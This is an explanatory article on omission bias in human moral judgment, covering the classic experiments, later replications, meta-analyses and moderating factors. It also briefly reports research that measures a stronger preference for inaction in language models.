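# Omission bias in human moral judgment and in language models

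## What omission bias is and how it is measured

Omission bias is the tendency to condemn a harmful act more than an equally harmful failure to act. It also affects choices, as many people prefer to do nothing even when acting would lead to less harm. Suppose two gardeners each want to ruin a rival's seedlings before the village show. On a frosty night, Anna switches off her rival's greenhouse heater. Ben finds that his rival's heater has cut out and could easily switch it back on, but he leaves it off. Both know the frost will kill the seedlings, and it does in both greenhouses. Many people would think worse of Anna than of Ben.

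Psychologists have studied reactions of this kind since around 1990, at first with stories about spiteful rivals and decisions about vaccinating children. Philosophers dispute the word "bias" because many of them hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger preference for inaction in language models than in people. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they train it further so that it behaves like a chatbot, with particular habits in what it will and won't say.

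### Acts, omissions and the default course

The default course is what happens if the agent does nothing. If Anna does nothing, the heater keeps running and the seedlings live, but if Ben does nothing, the heater stays off and they freeze. An act is something an agent does that changes the default course. An omission occurs when an agent doesn't do something he knows he could do, so the default course continues.

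Whether something counts as an act or an omission has little to do with bodily movement. A surgeon's nod is an act if the operation would not have gone ahead without it. Ben would still be omitting to act if he paced beside the cold heater all night.

Because an omission requires ability and knowledge, few failures to act count as one. People in the next town didn't switch Ben's rival's heater back on either, but this wasn't an omission because they didn't know about it. English speakers who write about omissions often use the word for any absence at all. In German, French, Italian or Polish, according to Willemsen (2018), in *Omissions and expectations*, people call a friend's absence an omission but regard anyone else's as nothing at all. The distinction between acts and omissions is also close to the philosophical distinction between doing harm and allowing it, though the two may not coincide.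 For example, an actor who spoils a performance by staying at home may be doing harm through an omission.

### What has to be equal

If people judge Anna more harshly, they may do so for reasons other than her having acted. People who fail to prevent a harm often didn't know it was coming, while those who cause one have often gone to some trouble to do it, which suggests that they meant it. In the classic paper *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) accept these as good reasons for treating acts and omissions differently in most of life. They study the difference in judgment that remains when such reasons don't apply.

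So an experimenter who wants to attribute a difference in judgment to the act or omission itself has to hold the outcome, the intention, the agent's knowledge, the certainty of the harm and the effort equal. Certainty is the easiest of these to overlook. If one victim swallows a poison that is sure to kill and another is left in a river but might swim ashore, the experimenter is comparing a certain death with a probable one. The omission can also be the more certain to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates this with a poisoner whose doses have a 20% chance of failing and a person who guarantees a plant's death by not watering it when no one else can. Avoiding a killing usually takes less effort than carrying out a rescue, but throwing someone a life preserver is easy, and Anna and Ben each had only a switch to deal with.

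Spranca and colleagues kept intention, outcome and knowledge constant between the act and the omission, and made the difference in effort trivial. They also avoided stories in which concern about setting a precedent could explain the answer. For example, someone who refuses to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten may worry that giving in would encourage more such ultimatums. In that case, the refusal is weak evidence of omission bias.

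Readers may see differences between an act and an omission even when a story is written to make the two equal. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) gave 313 people stories in which a wrongdoer wants the same harm whether he speaks up or keeps quiet. People who read the versions with an act still saw more intention in his behaviour and a stronger causal link between it and the result. Careful researchers therefore ask participants what they think the agent intended.

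### Three claims in one phrase

The term "omission bias" combines three claims: that people judge harmful acts and harmful omissions differently, that the cases are otherwise equal, and that judging them differently is a mistake. An experiment can settle whether people's judgments differ. Whether the cases are otherwise equal depends on the experiment's design and on some evidence about how participants read the stories. Ratings cannot show that it is a mistake to think worse of Anna, because that depends on whether it matters morally that she acted, which is a question for moral argument.

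Spranca and colleagues are fairly open that calling the harsher rating of the act a bias rests on an ethical assumption. Relying on arguments by philosophers, they assume that acts and omissions do not differ morally in their matched cases. By "bias" they mean a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones, so a person can have the bias and still deny it after reflection. At the end of the paper, they concede that people might make better moral judgments overall by sticking to the distinction than by reasoning each case from first principles, in which case omission bias would be "not necessarily an error". They doubt this but leave it for others to investigate.

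Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, use the more neutral term "omission effect" and state it with the proviso "all else being equal". This wording describes a difference in judgment between otherwise equal cases without implying that the difference is an error.

### Comparing ratings

The older way to measure omission bias is to ask for ratings. Spranca and colleagues gave participants stories with several endings that differed from the moment of decision. In some endings the wrongdoer acted, and in others he did not intervene. Participants rated each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). In the best-known story, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill.

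Many participants gave both kinds of ending the same number, so the researchers considered only which ending each person rated worse, not how much worse. They also collected written reasons. If someone explained a difference in ratings by a difference in intention, the researchers counted that person as having made no distinction, a cautious choice that made the effect harder to find.

They put the endings side by side because a reader who sees only the act will probably infer a stronger wish to do harm than a reader who sees only the omission, while a reader who sees both can tell that the wish is the same. The drawback is that participants can also see what the experimenter is varying and may adjust their answers to it. Jamison and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each participant only one ending per story and comparing groups, with extra questions to check comprehension. But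 this design is also the most vulnerable to groups making different guesses about intention, and this did happen. It seems hard to avoid both problems at once.

How to interpret the ratings also depends heavily on what participants were asked to rate. Spranca and colleagues asked about the man's morality in this situation. If they had asked about his character in general, a harsher rating for the act might have been reasonable even in their view, since they allow that harmful acts could be a better sign of poor character than harmful omissions.

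Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, note that researchers use "omission bias" both broadly, for a preference for not acting whenever something might go wrong, and narrowly, for cases of harm and blame. They recommend separating people's verdicts on harmful conduct from their own reluctance to act when harm is possible. A parent who declines a vaccine is trying to avoid harm, while the tennis player is trying to cause it, so studies of choices and studies of moral judgments may well involve different motives. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 measured effects and found larger ones for morality and blame than for decisions.

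### Reversing the default

A single choice is harder to interpret than a pair of ratings. In the standard dilemma of moral psychology, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The option that saves the most lives is also the one that requires acting. Crone and Laham (2017) object in *Utilitarian preferences or action preferences?* that dilemmas like this one confound a moral code with a preference for acting. Someone who doesn't divert the trolley may be following a rule against killing or may just dislike intervening, and their choice doesn't show which.

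The remedy is a reversed-default pair, which is two versions of one dilemma with the same two possible outcomes. Doing nothing leads to one outcome in the first version and to the other in the second. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 of these pairs to test language models. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. If the driver does nothing, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. A respondent can answer the pair in four ways, because each version offers a choice between acting and doing nothing.

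| Friend is waiting for the driver's word | Friend is about to kill the deer | What happens to the deer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the friend to do it (act) | Let the friend go ahead (inaction) | Dies quickly in both versions | Keeps to one outcome: euthanasia |
| Say nothing (inaction) | Stop the friend (act) | Goes on suffering in both versions | Keeps to one outcome: no euthanasia |
| Say nothing (inaction) | Let the friend go ahead (inaction) | Suffers in one version, dies quickly in the other | Inaction in both: omission bias |
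| Tell the friend to do it (act) | Stop the friend (act) | Dies quickly in one version, suffers in the other | Act in both: action bias |

This method lets researchers measure the bias without deciding what is best for the deer. A respondent who thinks euthanasia is kind and one who thinks it is wrong will each act in one version and not in the other, so neither counts as biased. If a respondent acts in neither version, the deer dies quickly in one and suffers for longer in the other. A respondent who cares only about the deer's fate, and isn't indifferent about it, has then once chosen the outcome they think is worse. Lee and colleagues give a medical example of the harm this could do. An adviser with the bias would let an operation go ahead if it were already scheduled but would decline to arrange it if it weren't, even for the same patient with the same risks and benefits.

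Lee and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the respondent chooses inaction in both versions, the share in which the respondent acts in both, and the share in which the respondent chooses the same outcome in both. The three shares add up to one. Reporting all three matters because a respondent can move from omission bias to action bias, a preference for acting whatever the outcome.

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state of affairs. It differs from omission bias because preserving that state can take an act: Ben would have had to flick the switch to keep the seedlings alive. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two biases in a 1992 experiment that Feldman and colleagues describe. A manager was going to move an investor's money to a different investment unless the investor objected. Participants attributed more regret to an investor who objected and then lost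 money than to one who let the move happen and lost money, even though objecting preserved the status quo.

A respondent may choose inaction in both versions of a pair for reasons other than a dislike of acting. In Lee and colleagues' questions, "no" always means doing nothing (will you have your friend do it, will you stop your friend), so a respondent who merely tends to answer "no" would produce the same pattern.

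A deeper difficulty is that swapping the default tends to change other things too. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, make this objection to earlier experiments on people. In one dilemma from those experiments, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save several others. In the swapped version, another surgeon is about to do this and the question is whether to stop him. Baron and Goodwin argue that the two versions do not put equal moral weight on each side, because the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than any norm that requires stopping a colleague. Stopping someone may also provoke retaliation or undermine a line of authority, and he may have made his decision because he knows something the person stopping him does not. The deer case has a milder form of the same flaw, because a friend who has made up his mind provides some evidence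 about the state of the deer, unlike a friend who is waiting to be told.

Baron and Goodwin also point out that a person who consistently follows the rule "first, do no harm" will repeatedly choose inaction when both options lead to some harm. Such a person looks inconsistent only to someone who assumes that outcomes are all that matter. Lee and colleagues measure a preference for inaction that remains after the swap, and they state that it does not imply that acting or holding back is morally superior.

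## The experiments that established the asymmetry

The best-known evidence for omission bias comes from six experiments that Spranca and colleagues ran with students, each with fewer than 60 participants. They paid participants by the hour and asked for written reasons because they wanted considered judgments. If someone has read both endings of a scenario, thought them over, and still condemns the act more than the omission, carelessness is a poor explanation.

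### The tennis player and the witness

In the tennis story, John West, the best player at his club, has reached the final of its tournament against the professional Ivan Lendl. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. Before the two meet for dinner at the club the night before the match, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Lendl has chosen. In another, Lendl orders Italian dressing and John gets him to switch to the house dressing. In the omission ending, Lendl orders the house dressing unprompted and John says nothing, although he realises that a warning would change Lendl's mind. Each time, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. In three more endings, John behaves in the same three ways but Lendl wins anyway.

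Of the 57 participants, 37 rated each omission as less bad than either of the matching acts. Only one person rated an omission as worse.

In the second story, Ellen sees a car accident. She knows that Lyle, a man from her town, caused it by failing to stop at a junction, but she doesn't want him punished. She either tells the police that the other driver failed to stop or tells them nothing. Here 39 of the 57 rated each omission as less bad than the matching act, and nobody did the reverse.

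Among people who rated the act and the omission differently, the gap ranged from 1 to 70 points on the 100-point scale and averaged about 28. Many of them also made the distinction when setting damages. When asked what a jury should award Lendl if he sued, 34 participants would have made John pay more for a recommendation than for staying silent, and none would have made him pay less.

The witness story produced a slightly stronger result, but it is the weaker test because Ellen's act is a lie to the police. Many people would consider that wrong even if it harmed nobody, and several participants gave the wrongness of lying as their reason. John's recommendation is underhand too, but he doesn't have to say anything false.

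### Making the intentions equal

Even when the endings are seen side by side, the silent John may not have intended to recommend the dressing. Spranca and colleagues addressed this doubt in their second experiment by having Lendl order the dressing himself just as John is about to recommend it. Similarly, Ellen is about to lie when she overhears one police officer blame the other driver and a second officer agree. Both characters would have acted if they had needed to, so whether they act or not depends only on luck.

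The researchers asked 36 people whether the two endings differed in intention and whether John's behaviour was equally immoral in both. They asked the same about Ellen. In each story, 33 people saw no difference in intention. Of those, 10 still thought John's behaviour was worse when he spoke, and 5 thought Ellen's was worse when she lied. Nobody thought either omission was worse. The result for Ellen is too small to be reliable by itself.

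In the tennis story, the share of people showing the bias fell from about two thirds to under a third. This comparison can't establish that perceived intention accounts for half or more of the original effect, because the new version also left out whether Lendl fell ill and replaced the numerical ratings with a direct question about whether the two endings were equally immoral. That question may have nudged people towards answering that they were. The firmer result comes from the ten people who condemned John more for speaking. They had already said that his intention was the same, so a difference in perceived intention can't explain their answers.

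### The runaway train

In the third experiment, participants ranked four endings to a story in which a mechanic called Sam sees a train rolling down a slope. He can leave it on its track or switch it to another, and men are working at the bottom of both. In two endings, there are three men on the train's own track and two on the other, and Sam either switches the train towards the two or leaves it heading for the three. In the other two, the numbers are swapped, and he either leaves the train heading for two men or switches it towards three.

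Of the 32 people who gave usable rankings, 21 ranked switching the train towards three men below letting it run towards three men, and none did the reverse. If people react more strongly to all acts than to omissions, they should also have ranked switching the train towards two men above letting it run towards two. Only 10 did, while 9 ranked the switch lower. Acting therefore added more blame for harmful choices than credit for helpful ones.

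This pattern also counts against explaining the asymmetry by intention. People who see more intention in acts than in omissions should give Sam extra credit for meaning to help as well as extra blame for meaning to harm. But Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, objected that participants may have seen the switch towards three men as deliberately endangering an extra person, without seeing the failure to switch away from three that way. This objection seems fair, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for steering a train from two men towards three.

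Four participants went further, ranking Sam's switching the train towards two men no higher than his letting it run towards three. For them, avoiding the act mattered at least as much as the extra man at risk.

### Choosing a treatment

In the fourth experiment, Spranca and colleagues avoided the problem of other people's motives by asking 48 participants to imagine making a medical decision themselves, as a doctor, as the patient, and as a public health official deciding for many patients. In one version, an infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure is certain to prevent this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Other versions swap the two percentages. Participants rated both options from −100 to 100, with higher numbers for better decisions. The average ratings for the doctor's decision were as follows.

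| Version | Doing nothing | Treating |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing carries the 20% risk, treating 15% | −38 | 53 |
| Treating carries the 20% risk, doing nothing 15% | 63 | −52 |

The size of the risk had by far the largest influence on these ratings, but doing nothing was rated higher at each level of risk (−38 against −52 for the riskier option, and 63 against 53 for the safer one). Averaged over all three roles, inaction was rated 16 points higher. The gap was 11 points for the doctor, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, though the roles did not differ reliably. A rule against harming other people can't explain the preference for inaction in the patient's case, because a patient who chooses badly for himself wrongs nobody else.

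Someone could rate inaction higher at every level of risk and still always choose the safer option, but some participants preferred inaction even when it was riskier. Participants favoured doing nothing in 19 of 144 comparisons (13%) where it was the riskier option, but favoured treatment in only 3 of 144 (2%) where treatment was riskier. So a small minority would accept a greater chance of brain damage to avoid causing it themselves. In most comparisons, though, participants' dislike of acting did not override the difference in risk.

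### What would have happened without the agent

Acts usually differ from omissions in several ways at once, and the last two experiments tested these differences separately. In the fifth experiment, 27 participants compared endings that differed in one feature at a time, such as whether the agent moved, whether anyone could detect what he was doing, or whether there was also another cause.

In the most revealing story, a soldier wants to avoid a difficult mission, so he doesn't want a radio message to arrive. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it like that. In another, his body is blocking the antenna and he stays where he is. He does nothing in either case, but if he had been somewhere else, the message would have got through only in the second. Fourteen of the 27 participants judged him worse for blocking the antenna than for leaving it pointing the wrong way.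 Fourteen also made the corresponding distinction between two acts, judging him worse for turning the antenna the wrong way than for walking away from an antenna that worked only while he stood beside it.

In the sixth experiment, Spranca and colleagues asked people which features of each story made a moral difference. They analysed the answers of 20 people, after excluding 12 who saw no moral difference anywhere or gave extraneous reasons. When the endings differed in a single feature, the only one that reliably made a difference was whether the outcome would have happened in the agent's absence. So some people compare what the agent did with what would have happened without him. That is usually the same as what happens if he does nothing, but the soldier blocking the antenna is an exception. Participants often linked this feature to causation, arguing that a person doesn't cause what would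 have happened without him.

Spranca and colleagues note that most participants in most of their experiments did not distinguish between acts and omissions. Majorities did distinguish them in the original tennis and witness stories and in the train story, but elsewhere the pattern usually came from a minority. The better evidence for a real effect is that so few participants condemned the omission more than the act. If the differences had been noise, about as many participants would have condemned the omission more as condemned the act more. An average such as the 16-point gap in the medical case poorly describes the typical participant because it mixes people who see no difference with people who see a large one.

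### How much risk from a vaccine

The medical case offered two fixed risks. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron varied the risk of acting to find the point at which people would no longer act. According to Baron and Ritov's later summary, participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Ritov and Baron asked participants for the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

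A parent trying only to maximize the child's chance of survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9, and the average limit in this reluctant group was about 5. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000 and leave the child with a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from the disease. In effect, the average reluctant participant counted one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the disease. Some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine.

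The bias shrank sharply when the researchers specified that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. Baron and Ritov suggest that this led people to count deaths from the vaccine and deaths from flu together. It may also have removed the worry of killing a child who would otherwise have lived.

The 1990 paper also examined ambiguity, the sense that some missing information would settle how large a risk is. Participants learned that a "risk group" of children was more likely to die from the vaccine, but that no test could tell them whether their own child belonged to it. The overall chance of death stayed the same, so this information gave them no reason to change their answer. They still became more reluctant to vaccinate, and Ritov and Baron could not explain this by participants assuming that their own child was in the group. A risk group for dying of the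 disease had no such effect. Ritov and Baron note that it is ordinarily prudent to find out whether a child is at special risk before acting, but here nobody could find out.

Parents' answers to these hypothetical questions are somewhat related to what they do. Baron and Ritov cite work by Asch and colleagues in which mothers who showed the bias were more likely to resist the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Parents with a stronger omission bias also gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less, according to *When taking action means accepting responsibility*. But these are correlations, and parents' existing distrust of vaccines might influence their answers. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, doubt that the vaccination studies show a general bias towards inaction.

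### Harm that saves more people

John and Ellen want to do harm that benefits only themselves or a friend. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) looked for the same asymmetry in dilemmas where one person's death saves five others.

In one of their stories, a boxcar is rolling towards five people. Evan can pull a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into its path, which will slow it down and save the five. In the matching story, the man will fall unless Jeff pulls a lever to prevent it, and his fall will save the five. In both stories, one man's death is the means of saving five people. The only difference is that Evan makes the man fall and Jeff lets him fall.

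The researchers analysed ratings from 332 online participants on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). In all six pairs of stories contrasting an act with an omission, participants on average rated the act as less permissible. The difference was 0.7 points for the Evan and Jeff pair and ranged from about a quarter of a point to 1.7 points across the six pairs.

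That is more than a sixfold range for what is supposedly the same contrast, so the details of a dilemma must matter a great deal, and the result from any single story is a poor guide to the size of omission bias in general. Participants also varied a lot. In most pairs, the standard deviation of the individual differences was about two points. This was larger than the average difference in every pair, which suggests that many participants saw no difference or rated the omission as worse.

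Cushman and colleagues then tested whether people could explain their judgments. They showed participants pairs of stories, reminded them which one they had judged more permissible, and asked why. Coders counted an explanation as sufficient if it mentioned a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings. For the pairs contrasting acts with omissions, 81% of the explanations were sufficient.

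The study also tested two other principles, which participants explained less well. For the principle that harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it, 60% of explanations were sufficient. For the principle that harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, only 32% were. When faced with their own ratings, participants denied any moral difference between intended and foreseen harm in 17% of explanations, compared with 2% for acts and omissions.

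The percentages, including the 81%, are shares of explanations rather than of people, and each person could give up to five. The researchers asked for explanations only from those who had judged the act worse. A quarter of the sample had studied some moral philosophy, where the distinction is a standard topic. Cushman and colleagues also accept that participants may have worked out the principle only when asked for one. Even so, most of the explanations cited a difference that people were prepared to defend, which makes it hard to regard omission bias as a blind reaction that people would disown as soon as they noticed it.

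These dilemmas all concern life and death. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, found that people also judged omissions less harshly for offences as different as cannibalism, cheating and littering. For injury, the average wrongness rating was 20.0 for the act and 11.8 for the omission. The gap was much smaller for littering (12.1 against 9.8) and too small to be reliable for marijuana. These averages cover only people who thought at least one version of the offence was wrong, because the researchers excluded anyone who rated both zero.

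### Repeating the tennis experiment

Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis and witness experiment in 2020 with Americans recruited online. They preregistered the study, meaning they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on record before collecting any data. This makes it harder for researchers to adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want.

Participants again judged the acts more harshly. When John won the match, for example, they rated his immorality at an average of 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the witness story. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.45 means that, about 62% of the time, a randomly chosen person who read about the act will give a harsher rating than a randomly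 chosen person who read about the omission.

Jamison and colleagues describe this as slightly weaker than expected, which seems to understate the difference. By their own conversion, the original effects were 1.21 and 1.46, roughly three times as large as in the replication. The conversion is crude, though, because it uses counts of people who compared the endings side by side, whereas people in the replication saw only one ending per story.

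In the replication, the size of the effect also depended on which act was compared with silence. Participants judged John more harshly for changing Lendl's mind about the Italian dressing (*d* = 0.60) than for recommending the house dressing before Lendl had chosen (*d* = 0.30). A likely reason is that John clearly alters the course of events when Lendl has already ordered something else, whereas if he speaks first, he doesn't know for sure what Lendl would have ordered.

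Participants also judged the acts to be more intentional, so the replication can't show how much of the difference comes from acting itself. The second experiment by Spranca and colleagues is still the better evidence on that point, though it had only 36 participants.

In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people expect more regret when a bad outcome follows from acting, as when an investor switches shares and does worse than if he had kept the old ones. Jamison and colleagues therefore expected participants to attribute more regret to John and Ellen when they acted, but participants attributed more regret to them when they kept quiet. The effect was small, with a *d* of 0.18 for John and 0.26 for Ellen. The 95% confidence interval for John runs from −0.05 to 0.42, so there may be no difference. For Ellen it runs from 0.04 to 0.48 and only just excludes zero.

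The researchers offer two explanations. Participants may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win, or they may have condemned him for acting and so been unwilling to credit him with remorse. The ratings fit the second explanation fairly well, because people who considered the behaviour more immoral also saw less regret in it. The two kinds of story are also quite different, since Kahneman and Tversky's investor is unhappy with the result of his decision, whereas John has exactly what he wanted when his plan works.

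### Pooling the studies

In *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45, measured by Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. This closely matches the replication, but the agreement is less reassuring because the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 0.14 (a barely noticeable effect) to 0.77 (a large one).

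One reason for the uncertainty is that the studies disagree. Yeung, Yay and Feldman presented an earlier analysis for the same project in a 2020 poster, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*. They estimated that 94% of the variation between results went beyond what chance differences between samples would produce (*I*² = 94%). Some studies found almost no effect or even the opposite one. With so much variation, the average is a poor prediction of what the next experiment will find.

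The poster also reported an average effect of 0.80. The published figure is little more than half that, although both analyses cover 21 samples from 13 articles. The difference probably comes from decisions about which measurements to include and how to combine them, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either number.

Pooled averages can also be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Tests for this publication bias gave mixed results, but the effect survived most of the corrections for it. Yeung and colleagues also had to exclude many studies that did not report enough statistics, and nobody knows whether including them would have raised or lowered the average.

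In the poster's comparison, studies that showed participants both endings found a larger omission bias than studies that showed only one. If the bias came mainly from guesses about intention, seeing both endings should have reduced it. However, the difference was statistically reliable in only one of two models the researchers used, and participants' awareness of what the experimenter was varying could also explain it.

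The evidence for omission bias is weaker in people's own behavior than in their judgments of others. In three experiments, *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* (2017) tested whether people find it easier to be selfish by doing nothing. Participants chose between a selfish and a fair division of money between themselves and another person, with one option already ticked. In some versions the ticked option took effect if they did nothing, and in others they had to act to confirm it. This separates the effect of doing nothing from the effect of going along with a suggested option. When the selfish option was ticked, participants were not reliably more likely to choose it if they could do so by doing nothing than if they had to act.

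## When the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

Omissions usually leave the world as it was, and they are often what people expect of someone who has no particular duty to step in. Either fact could make a harmful omission look better than a harmful act, even to people who see no moral difference between acting and not acting. Researchers have therefore designed cases that separate the effects of the status quo, expectations, and acting itself.

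### Keeping things as they are

*Status-quo and omission biases* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) describes an investor whose manager will move his money unless he objects. In cases like this, participants preferred inaction even though it brought change, in line with the extra regret they attributed to the investor who objected. If they had been attached mainly to the present state of affairs, they should have favoured acting to preserve it.

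Ritov and Baron also tested other combinations of action and change, which they summarise in their 1994 paper. Participants showed no preference for the status quo when both options required an act, but they still preferred the omission when both options led to something new. The researchers also found no status quo bias in a matching task, which required no action. These results suggest that much of what looks like attachment to the status quo is a preference for inaction.

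Maurice Schweitzer later also found omission bias when neither option preserved the status quo, but unlike the earlier study, he found some status quo bias when neither option was an omission. The two preferences are probably distinct and usually favour the same option. When they conflict, people can choose inaction over the status quo. Feldman and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where people who are not yet donors tend to go along with enrolment if it is the default, although this changes their status.

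### Bad outcomes and good ones

If people simply disliked acts, they would also think less of a good act than of an equally good omission. Responses to the runaway train story already gave some reason to doubt that people simply dislike acts, since participants condemned Sam for switching the train towards more men but were divided when he switched it towards fewer.

Baron and Ritov tested this by asking 62 students about hypothetical shareholders. Each question described two people who ended the year with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by staying put, and asked which of them felt better. When the result was the worse of the two possible results, 42 students chose the person who stayed put, whether both people had made money or both had lost it. When it was the better of the two, 24 chose the person who stayed put, while 36 (for gains) and 34 (for losses) chose the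 one who switched. The preference for the switcher is too small to be reliable by itself, but the shift between worse and better outcomes is reliable.

In this pattern, which psychologists call amplification, an act intensifies the reaction to an outcome, whether that reaction is good or bad. The students were predicting feelings rather than making moral judgments. For moral judgments, Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets reported in 2016 that the difference between acts and omissions is not the same for praise as for blame.

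### Doing what is normal

Harmful acts also tend to be unusual. In *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Prentice and Koehler (2003) object that most studies of omission bias did not control for how unusual the behavior was. For example, Americans may condemn active euthanasia more than passive euthanasia partly because active euthanasia is unusual in their country.

To separate the two, they gave 211 students, acting as jurors, a malpractice case about a cancer patient who had died. After looking at her test results, her doctor had either switched her treatment or left it unchanged. Her final treatment was either conventional or unconventional. In every version, three credible experts testified that she would have lived a normal, cancer-free life on the other treatment. The table shows the share of jurors who found the doctor negligent.

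| Doctor's decision | Unconventional treatment | Conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the treatment | 68% | 48% |
| Left it unchanged | 62% | 50% |

Across both treatments, 58% of jurors blamed the doctor who switched and 56% blamed the one who didn't. The average damages were $1.9 million and $1.7 million. Neither difference was reliable. Whether the treatment was conventional mattered much more. When the jurors deliberated in small groups, 76% of the juries found against the doctor who used the unconventional treatment, compared with 50% for the conventional one.

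In a second experiment, 92 jurors judged a financial adviser who either kept or replaced a client's inherited shares, after which the portfolio lost most of its value. Their judgments again depended on whether the shares were unconventional. Whether the adviser had replaced the shares or kept them made little difference, with 57% finding him negligent in the first case and 52% in the second.

These results are weaker evidence against omission bias than they look. If the groups of jurors were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point difference in the doctor's case runs from roughly −11 to +15 points, which is consistent with a moderate omission bias. The interval for the adviser is even wider. A doctor who keeps giving a treatment he chose is also a doubtful example of an omission, because he is still treating the patient. The adviser who leaves inherited shares alone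 is a better example, though his client came to him for a decision. Jurors may also reasonably take following convention as evidence of care. Prentice and Koehler themselves caution that omission bias may still be important.

Baron and Ritov (2004) responded with new data in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. They also found a bias towards what is normal, but it was small and could not explain the omission bias in the same data.

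Normality seems to affect regret more strongly. Feldman and colleagues describe work by Marcel Zeelenberg and others in which a decision followed a loss, so people expected the decision-maker to act. The usual pattern of greater regret for acting than for doing nothing then weakened and sometimes reversed.

### Roles and duties

A person's role can turn an excusable omission into a serious one. If it were Ben's job to look after the greenhouse, few people would excuse him for leaving the heater off.

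*Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who does harm and the victim, for example whether they were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) cite the results as support for the view that people judge the same behaviour differently depending on who does it, and hold those in authority more responsible. Extra responsibility only shrinks the asymmetry if it adds more blame to the omission than to the act. That seems plausible in the greenhouse, because everyone has a duty not to switch the heater off, but only a caretaker has the job of switching it back on.

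A 2016 paper by Willemsen and Reuter argued that earlier experimenters had failed to check whether the act and the omission broke equivalent rules. When Willemsen and Reuter made the rules equivalent, the omission effect disappeared, even if the agent foresaw and intended the harm.

How much this undermines the effect depends on where the unequal duties come from. Some come from a role, such as a caretaker's job, and an experimenter can add these to a story or take them out. But many people also believe that everyone has a stricter duty not to cause harm than to prevent it, which is roughly the doing/allowing distinction. An experimenter who stipulates equal duties removes that belief from the comparison along with the differences in role, so it is not very surprising that the ratings come out equal. The result is good evidence that people will condemn an omission as harshly as an act if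 they think it breaks an equally strong duty, but they may not think the duties are equally strong in everyday cases.

### Is there a general preference for inaction?

The dispute over how general omission bias is began in earnest with the vaccination studies. In the subtitle of their 2003 paper, Connolly and Reb asked where the "omission" was and where the "bias" was. One difficulty is that the average limit Ritov and Baron reported in 1990, 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children to prevent a disease that kills 10, covers only the reluctant participants, so it doesn't show which way the whole group leaned. A parent who would accept 12 vaccine deaths to prevent the same disease has an action bias and is left out of that average. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data, collected using methods they considered appropriate, and again found omission bias.

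In 2000, Anthony Patt and Richard Zeckhauser used surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions to argue that people are biased towards action. In their view, people often have good reasons to prefer action but carry the preference over to cases where those reasons don't apply. Baron and Ritov concede that their own participants differed substantially and that some showed action bias. They argue that omission bias is still worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it. This is a reasonable defence for vaccines, since refusals by a minority can do a lot of damage, but in making it they give up any claim that people in general lean towards inaction.

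The third challenge concerned protected values, which people think nobody should trade off against anything else. Someone might hold, for example, that no amount of money could justify letting a species die out. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, start from the idea that such values come from rules about actions, such as a rule against destroying species. If so, people who hold them should object especially strongly to harmful acts, and less to harmful omissions. Three experiments supported this prediction.

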